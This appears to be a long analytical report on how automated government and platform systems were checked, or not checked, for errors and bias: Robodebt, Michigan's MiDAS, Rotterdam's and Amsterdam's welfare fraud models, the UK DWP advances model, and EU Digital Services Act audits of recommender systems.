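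The department knew how to do this work, because its officers had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year by hand and could require employers to provide more detailed pay records. Some records would have been missing, since the scheme reached back about five years and some employers had closed. Leaving those cases out would have biased the result, because people with short, casual jobs are probably the least likely to have complete records. The Ombudsman could also have asked for such a sample in 2017, instead of relying on the business rules.

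A sample alone probably would not have ended the scheme, since officials had already carried on despite tribunal rulings against individual debts. The Royal Commission found that a minister had publicly cited debt-accuracy statistics that he knew could not be right, the Goulburn Post reported. But a published error rate would have given the Ombudsman, Parliament and the press evidence to test such claims. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government open the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to audit the technical side of these systems and their effects on people.

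### MiDAS: findings of fraud without the facts

Michigan automated a more serious accusation, fraud. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. According to Bridge Michigan, the system was designed to operate without human oversight. The official document in each case was a fraud determination, a formal finding by the state against a named person. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud from October 2013 to August 2015.

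The state later reviewed its own findings in stages:

| State's announcement | Cases | Share of reviewed cases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Part of a group of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

The first figure became widely known through reports such as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying count of 20,965 cases, out of 22,427, that were not fraud. The second figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

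These percentages differ because the state looked at different groups of cases. Nothing suggests that it chose the first group at random, so 93% should not be applied to the whole system, although headlines have used it that way. The August figure is a better guide because it covers far more cases, but it leaves out people who had appealed. All three are the state's own conclusions about its earlier decisions, so they are stronger evidence than accusations from claimants or politicians. When the review ended, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

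Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a fault in how the agency imported data into MiDAS, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. A supervisor could have discovered the problem in the first weeks by drawing ten fraud findings at random and reading the files. If 70% of findings are wrong, the chance that all ten are right is about six in a million. The US Department of Labor, which took part in the 2016 review, could have asked for the same check at any time in the previous three years.

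### Rotterdam: a model nobody tested for bias

A caseworker reviewing a single file can spot a false debt or a baseless fraud finding, but can't tell whether the system singles out women or immigrants, because that pattern appears only across many people. Rotterdam had this problem when it used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients and choose whom to investigate.

The city initially developed the model with the consulting firm Accenture, according to Global Voices' *Undertones*. Its inputs included age, sex, marital status, language skills, the length of a person's last romantic relationship and their ability to influence others. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Follow the Money persuaded the city to share the model's structure, and the city accidentally sent its training data too. They found that being a woman, a parent, multilingual or in one's twenties or thirties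 raised the risk score. Experts judged the model only marginally better than choosing people at random.

Rotterdam could hand over code and data, but the city said it had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. This is the city's account of its testing, not a legal finding of discrimination. France's social security agency also confirmed to the journalists that it had never audited its model for bias.

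The missing test would have been easier to run than its equivalent in lending, because Rotterdam's model already used sex, age and language as inputs, while American lenders often have to estimate applicants' race. Before launch, the city or Accenture could have scored past recipients and compared how often the model flagged each group. They could then have used the results of old investigations to estimate how many flagged people in each group had done nothing wrong. Those results would cover only people the city had chosen to investigate, so a pilot with some randomly chosen cases would have been better. Testing before launch does not guarantee that a model will be fair in use. Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, looked fair after it was corrected but proved unfair when it was used.

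### "A person makes the final decision"

In Rotterdam, a high score led to an investigation by city staff, who then had a chance to correct the model's mistakes. Governments often present this kind of human review as the main safeguard for an automated system.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some stress an official's freedom to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. They may follow bad advice, and they also overrule good advice, because they have trouble telling the two apart.

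Green also concludes that a promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and that it lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

The research does not prove that human review fails everywhere. A reviewer with enough time, the authority to disagree and information the algorithm lacked might catch many errors. But the quality of review then depends on the office, so someone has to measure it in each one.

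Robodebt relied on recipients to catch its errors, which is an especially weak form of review. Officials defended income averaging by saying that people could correct the figures first. But the agency left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters to push people online. Some recipients had moved house since claiming and never received the letter. Others logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income, without any warning that the program would use their answer to create a debt.

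### The UK's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has built a more careful form of human review. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. A machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk and sends the riskiest to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard".

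Staff see no risk score and are not told that the model selected the case. The department also mixes in some requests that the model had rated low-risk, so reviewers cannot safely assume that every case is suspicious. Both measures should reduce the temptation to defer to the model, which makes the safeguard more credible than a promise alone.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published its fairness analysis only after outside pressure. An internal analysis in February 2024 had found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it covered, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised the department for reporting that its fairness results raised no "immediate concerns" without publishing them.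 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and the department agreed to publish its analysis (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

The published version covers April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, it reports how often the model refers requests to staff and how often staff then decline those requests. The department counts a declined request as a correct referral. A value of 1 means the group's rate is the same as the comparison group's.

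| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model performed worst for older applicants. It was 2.8 times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65, yet staff declined a much smaller share of those referrals. The figures for people over 65 are more extreme but rest on very few requests. The department acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it, but still reported "minimal concerns" about discrimination, partly because staff make every decision and a referral delayed approved payments by a median of only one day.

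Whether the model appears to treat non-UK nationals fairly depends on the measure. A referral was about as likely to be correct for them as for UK nationals, but on the published ratios, non-UK applicants would be more than twice as likely to go through a review that ended in approval. For example, if the model referred 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and staff approved five of those, it would refer about 23 of every 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and staff would approve about 12.

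A more basic difficulty is that the department measures the model against the decisions of the same staff who correct it. If staff wrongly declined requests from non-UK nationals more often than other requests, the published measure would count those mistakes as correct referrals, and the model would look more accurate for that group. To rule this out, someone would have to recheck a random sample of staff decisions, as Human Services could have done with Robodebt's debts.

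The IMA, an outside body that monitors the rights of European citizens living in the UK, has since examined the model and closed its inquiry in August without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It had access that critics lack, visiting the department and seeing classified information, and it accepted that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. However, other variables can still act as proxies for nationality, as lenders' use of school default rates suggests. The IMA also drew on the department's own fairness assessment and its entry in a public register of government algorithms, so part of the assurance rested on earlier paperwork.

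### Measuring the reviewers

A simple way for an agency to check its human review is to measure the override rate, the share of the system's flags that reviewers reject. DWP staff never see the flag, so the equivalent there is the share of referred requests that they approve.

A low override rate could mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers agree with whatever it produces. To find out which, the agency needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate, which it can get by having specialists recheck a random sample of flags. Suppose they recheck 200 and find that 40 are wrong, an error rate of 20%. If reviewers reject only 2% of flags, they are catching at most a tenth of the mistakes. The agency can also compare override rates between reviewers, because someone who has never rejected a flag in a thousand cases is probably not reviewing them.

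The published record on the advances model includes only some of the figures needed for this calculation. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the department's top civil servant reported that staff had declined about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Readers cannot work out how often staff disagreed with the model because the letter does not give the total number of requests it referred, and DWP withheld the scale of the model's use from its register entry that same month. Schofield also wrote that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent.

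In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims all of the department's AI models had referred for investigation, what share of those referrals staff upheld, and how the rates varied between protected groups. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That wording does not cover a model that refers claims to staff for a check before payment.

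The second check is to seed known errors. A manager adds cases with a known right answer to the reviewers' normal work and counts how many they get right:

1. Prepare realistic files in which the system's flag is wrong, using old cases that specialists have already resolved.
2. Add files in which the flag is right, so that a reviewer who rejects everything does not get a perfect score.
3. Mix them with real cases, without telling reviewers which are which.
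4. Intercept the decisions on test files before they affect anyone, and compare them with the right answers.

If reviewers correct 15 of 50 seeded wrong flags, their catch rate is 30%, and the true rate probably lies between about 19% and 44%. An agency with that result could not honestly describe human review as its ultimate safeguard. Seeding takes more work than counting overrides, and reviewers may be more careful if they know some files are tests. But it directly measures whether reviewers notice mistakes, even when nobody knows how accurate the system is.

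It can also show that reviewers lack the information they need to catch an error. Even a careful officer would have no grounds to reject the debt if the file of the person with 20 fortnights out of work showed only the annual total of A$31,200 and the program's average. The remedy would be to give officers the fortnightly pay records rather than more training.

The DWP has another chance to build in both checks from the start. In November 2026 it was testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims staff should review, and it again said staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

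## Amsterdam's welfare model: fair after correction, unfair in use

Amsterdam wanted to avoid the mistakes of cities like Rotterdam, which had never tested its welfare model for bias. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would screen new welfare applications and flag some for investigation. The city took expert advice, consulted welfare recipients, measured the model's bias and corrected it. When the city tried the corrected model on live applications in 2023, the model was again wrong more often about some groups than others, though mostly not the same groups as before.

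Until then, caseworkers did this first screening by hand. An investigator who receives a flagged application can request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home, all while the applicant may be waiting for money they need. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city hoped that with Smart Check, fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of those investigations would find errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

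### Advice, approvals and objections

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

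Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each input. Staff can therefore see what raised a particular score, but they can't tell from one applicant's score whether the model is wrong about women more often than about men.

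The governance documents were extensive. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the public register of Dutch government algorithms, lists assessments of the model's effects on data protection and human rights, among others. It also describes three stages of human review. One enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and an official from another department would make the final decision. Staff would be trained not to trust the model too much. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), published that May, warned that AI systems can spread harmful patterns on a large scale.

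The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A later notice, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), accurately credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm but does not mention its opposition to the project.

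Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, also objected. He thought the model had problems that no technical adjustment could fix.

### A trial without consequences

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from between April 2021 and March 2022, and human experts re-examined the ones it flagged. The experts' conclusions did not affect the applicants, which makes this kind of trial safer than a pilot. It is also more informative than a test on the training files, because it uses ordinary applications and produces new judgements about them.

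According to Lighthouse Reports, the model in use was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. A flag counted as wrong if the experts decided the application had not deserved investigation.

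The city measured its own caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city needed this comparison to know whether the model would make the existing process better or worse.

### Four measures of the same model

As with Britain's model for benefit advances, whether Smart Check looks fair depends on the measure. The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model, before any correction, work out as follows:

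| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong with the application | 530 | 403 |
| Nothing wrong, but flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Application deserved investigation | 470 | 597 |
| Deserved investigation, and flagged | 209 | 353 |
| All flagged | 346 | 530 |

Four common measures of fairness use these numbers in different ways:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
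|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | Everyone flagged, divided by everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, divided by everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, divided by everyone with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, divided by everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

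On the first three measures, the model was worse for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rate matters most to honest applicants because it is the chance that the model will flag them. That chance was 44% for honest non-Dutch applicants and 26% for honest Dutch ones.

Taken alone, the false discovery rate could suggest the opposite bias, against Dutch people. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong about 40% of the time, compared with a third of the time for a non-Dutch applicant.

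The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to recheck the applications that the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged applications had nothing wrong.

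### Why the measures conflict

A little arithmetic shows why no correction could have satisfied all four measures. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing wrong:

- Dutch applicants: 25.9% × 0.530 = 13.7%
- Non-Dutch applicants: 43.9% × 0.403 = 17.7%

If the proportion of honest applicants differs between two groups, their false positive shares and false positive rates cannot both be equal, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. If the city had achieved its aim exactly, and the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the 1,000 Dutch applicants would include 530 honest people and the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants 403. An honest non-Dutch applicant would then have a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant. To equalize those chances while still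 wrongly flagging 137 Dutch applicants per 1,000, the model could wrongly flag only about 104 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000, which would make the false positive shares unequal.

Perfect equality on every measure is arithmetically impossible, but a better model could still reduce bias on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. If a better model caught the same number of bad applications but wrongly flagged only 80 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000, the gap between the groups would narrow, in percentage points, on all four measures.

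The conflict also depends on the groups having different true rates. Past investigation files are poor evidence of that because, like Rotterdam's, they cover only people the city chose to investigate. Weerts (2026) warns in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that such records do not give reliable error rates without further assumptions. For example, if caseworkers had sent only the most suspicious non-Dutch applications to investigators, the files would exaggerate how often non-Dutch applicants make errors.

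Dutch law also does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Weerts notes that the American 80% rule of thumb for hiring has no legal standing in the Netherlands, where a court would weigh a system's purpose, effectiveness and available alternatives case by case. Several of the 14 data professionals interviewed for the study thought developers should not have to make this judgement themselves.

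### Correcting the training data

The Smart Check team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. They used a technique called reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. A simplified example shows how it works:

1. The training data contain 100 files from people with a Western nationality, 40 of which deserved investigation, and 100 from people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of which did.
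2. The developers count each of those 60 non-Western files as 0.83 of a file, and each of the other 40 as 1.25 files.
3. They do the reverse for the Western group, counting each of the 40 files that deserved investigation as 1.25 and each of the other 60 as 0.83.
4. Each group now appears to contain 50 files that deserved investigation and 50 that did not.

A model trained on the reweighted files is less likely to treat an input as a warning sign merely because it is common among people with a non-Western nationality. Reweighting leaves the contents of the files unchanged, including any mistakes that past investigators made.

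Reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told reporters that the project could continue "because it was fair".

The reweighted model was fair on the measure and for the groups that the city had set out to correct. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because, as a spokesperson later confirmed, its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. De Zwart had warned officials of a similar problem in a letter. Reweighting might,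 for instance, reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against migrant women.

Weerts objects more generally that this kind of correction does not account for what caused a disparity. A model might make more mistakes about one group because it has too little useful data on them, because investigators labelled their files unfairly, or because their circumstances really differ. Reweighting treats all three cases alike, although the first calls for better data and the second for better labels.

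### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on incoming applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also failed at its main purpose. It increased the number of investigations instead of reducing them, and the people it flagged were hardly more likely to have a problem with their application than the people caseworkers used to flag. These results come from the city's own measurements, which the journalists analysed, and are not a legal finding of discrimination.

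The harm done by the wrong flags is less clear. If the first enforcement officer recognised a mistaken flag quickly, the applicant may have suffered only a short delay. The published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications independently. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody can tell whether caseworkers would have treated women and Dutch applicants any better that summer.

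The public register correctly lists Smart Check as out of use, but omits that it failed in practice. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city gave up on the model. It still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and as selecting applications better than staff do. Both claims reflect the tests that Smart Check passed before the pilot.

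### Possible explanations

The excess of investigations is the easiest failure to explain. More than half of the training files were cases that deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A score means something different when problems are this much rarer. Suppose that exactly half of the training files deserved investigation, compared with 7% of live applications:

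1. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 that an application deserves investigation, or about 1.27.
2. In live use, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096.
3. Odds of 0.096 are equivalent to a probability of about 9%.

The model would therefore flag people with only a 9% chance of a real problem. To flag only those with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. This calculation assumes that good and bad applications each look the same in live use as in the training files, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But it shows how a model can be reasonably accurate on its training data and still flag far too many people. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and the city could easily have raised it.

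Even this explanation is incomplete, because the earlier trial also used ordinary applications, and a threshold that was too low should have produced too many flags then too. Apparently, either something changed between the trial and the pilot, or the applications in the trial were less typical than they seemed.

Subjective labels may have contributed. "Deserves investigation" is a judgement rather than a fact like a missed loan payment, and the city admitted its labels were open to interpretation. The experts in the trial knew their decisions would affect nobody, and officers in the pilot may have applied a different standard.

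The reversal by nationality is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected. If non-Dutch applicants looked riskier in the old files mainly because of how caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, the correction would have adjusted for a pattern that did not exist among new applicants, and the model would have flagged too many Dutch people. This is a guess, but the city could test it by comparing the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications. Overcorrection does not readily explain the change for women, because the city reweighted the files by nationality, not by sex.

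Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, chance would be a much less likely explanation. A larger pilot could have settled the question, but it would also have exposed more people to a model that might be biased.

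After reweighting the model, the city could have taken the safer step of repeating the trial without consequences before the pilot, using applications from early 2023, and rechecking a random sample of those the model did not flag. If a change in the applicants caused the unfairness, this second trial would probably have revealed it before anyone faced an investigation. But only a pilot could have revealed a problem caused by how officers behave when a decision is real.

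### How far to trust the evidence

European data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records. Instead, the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind.

The journalists had to trust the city to some extent, since it could in principle have supplied false numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and their results largely matched the city's internal reports, which were unflattering. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were in substance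 the same. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, such as sex or citizenship, so the journalists could not use them to test de Zwart's warning about migrant women.

The figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants need some caution too, because Lighthouse Reports does not specify whether they come from the training files or the trial. They imply that around half of all applicants deserved investigation, which is much closer to the share in the training files than to the 7% that caseworkers flagged. They illustrate the conflict between the measures well but are a poor guide to how many people a live system would wrongly flag.

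Even so, few public systems have received this much outside scrutiny. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audited a public employment service using five years of its decisions, notes that independent evaluation of such systems in use is rare. Amsterdam may therefore have seemed unusually unsuccessful partly because it was more willing than most to measure and disclose its results.

### Stopping the model and keeping the caseworkers

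In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out trying again and said it was perhaps too early to use AI for this purpose.

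One can see this as the system working properly. The city decided in advance what to measure, measured it, and stopped when the results were bad. Goldman's board and the officials behind Robodebt also received warnings but carried on.

The critics think the city should never have got that far. De Zwart argued that officials had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still pursued a fundamentally bad idea. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, complained that councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, too late to debate whether such profiling was justified at all. Some organisations want to settle that question nationally. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and urged governments to stop using them immediately, without waiting for the law (Van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty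 International*).

Screening remained unfair after Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This troubled Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, and Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, who asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a model applies the same error to every applicant, while caseworkers differ. That is a reason to measure both, but the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

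In 2024 the alderman Groot Wassink told the council, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that enforcement staff would add some randomly chosen checks to those that follow a specific suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. Random checks would give the city an estimate of how often each group's applications really contain problems, which it lacked throughout the Smart Check project. But they are expensive, and some of the professionals Weerts interviewed said that inspectors see little point in checking people who almost certainly did nothing wrong. If the Participation Council's figure of 3% is right, 1,000 random checks would uncover only about 30 cases of fraud, too few for a precise comparison between groups.

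## Recommender systems: audits that check procedures

Europe's largest online platforms must by law assess the harm that might come from their recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos each user sees. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, most auditors examined how the platforms had documented their work and measured little of what the feeds showed people.

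### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Act's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, decides which services qualify and supervises them. The list now extends well beyond social media. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine, along with Reddit and Roblox, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

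Each company has three connected duties:

1. Assess the risks. At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them, the company must identify the risks its service creates for matters such as elections, public health and children's well-being. It must consider how its recommender system contributes.
2. Reduce them. The company's safeguards must be reasonable, proportionate and effective.
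3. Pay for an audit. An independent auditor judges whether the company complies with each obligation and recommends changes where it does not. The company must publish the auditor's report.

The Commission can also investigate a company itself, and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Failing a single obligation is enough to make an auditor's overall verdict negative, so that verdict is less informative than it may seem. In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall verdict, although 79% of the opinions on individual obligations were positive, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

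### An assurance standard applied to a feed

Most of the first auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for "assurance" on subjects other than past financial results. Assurance here means a professional's independent conclusion that something meets set criteria. Its five kinds of evidence are the usual techniques of a process audit. Suppose a platform has a rule that its feed must not show anyone too many dieting videos in a row:

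| Kind of evidence | What the auditor might do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the rule and the code that applies it | The code fails to recognise many dieting videos |
| Observation | Watch engineers review the rule's settings | The settings barely affect real feeds |
| Inquiry | Interview the manager responsible | The manager has never measured the effect |
| Confirmation | Ask an outside contractor whether it labelled the videos | The labels are inaccurate |
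| Re-performance | Run the rule on a few examples | A user's feed still fills with dieting videos over several weeks |

Replaying thousands of users' recommendations and counting the dieting videos would be a behavioural check. But the Commission's detailed audit rules make tests of algorithms compulsory only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel argues that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already given auditors plenty of reasons to doubt.

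### Different evidence for the same duty

EY refused to give any assurance on YouTube's algorithms. Its other audits contained similar statements, as did KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls the statement a white flag and argues that such problems are a reason to test an algorithm.

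EY examined the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description of them. This is a useful check on the description, but it does not show what the system recommends to a particular person. A platform's explanations for its recommendations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment.

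They also compared how auditors of four platforms checked the same legal duties:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed selects content | Compared the feed's output before and after changing the options | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
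| Do not use profiling to target advertising at minors | Reported that YouTube identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", but published no figure | Accepted the age that users state | Left the detection of minors unexamined, because of a Commission investigation |
| Do not target advertising using sensitive data, such as health | Confirmed that advertisers cannot select such categories | Relied on contracts that assign responsibility for the data | Tested that the system blocks forbidden keywords |

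Meta's treatment of minors shows how a platform's own definition can determine the result of an audit. The law applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. EY's audit defined this as the user's stated age, and Meta shows no advertisements to people who say they are under 18. A 14-year-old who claims to be 19 can therefore receive advertising based on profiling without affecting the audit's result. Meta or EY could have measured how many self-declared adults are minors by verifying the ages of a random sample who agreed to take part. X also relied on the age users entered, and FTI Consulting warned that minors there might see advertisements.

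EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. For Facebook, it used the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" where Meta had supplied one. Holznagel found no instance of EY calling one of those definitions inadequate. Campaign groups had complained, for example, that when users of Facebook and Instagram chose a feed without profiling, the choice did not persist, but EY's audit did not mention this as a problem.

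KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it acknowledged that it could not assess something, while EY reached positive conclusions about the other platforms despite comparable difficulties. Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors may be treating unsupported confidence as a sign of compliance. Their comparison covers only four reports, and EY wrote all of the favourable ones, so it cannot show whether the verdicts differ because of the auditors or the platforms. TikTok may have kept worse records, and the confidential versions of the reports may describe more thorough tests. Still, a platform has a reason to choose an auditor that expresses fewer doubts.

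### No opinion while the Commission investigates

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including its main duties to assess and reduce risks. KPMG gave no conclusion on six of TikTok's. Both firms belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating the same obligation. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen.

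Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows auditors to skip an obligation on these grounds. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so lack of access does not explain the omissions. This practice makes audits least informative about the obligations that regulators have the most reason to think a company has breached. At Facebook, EY's omissions included parts of the systems for reporting illegal content and handling complaints. Meta has since made formal commitments to improve both, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

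### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting, which is not one of the large accounting firms, took a different approach at X. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still gave opinions on the obligations in question. It worked to standards for auditing information systems rather than ISAE 3000. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) contains its findings:

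- X had not carried out a full risk assessment of each recommender system or set measures of whether each one worked well.
- X had not assessed the risks of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which it leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people.
- X's safeguards were ineffective at reducing systemic risks, and X did not adequately measure whether they worked.
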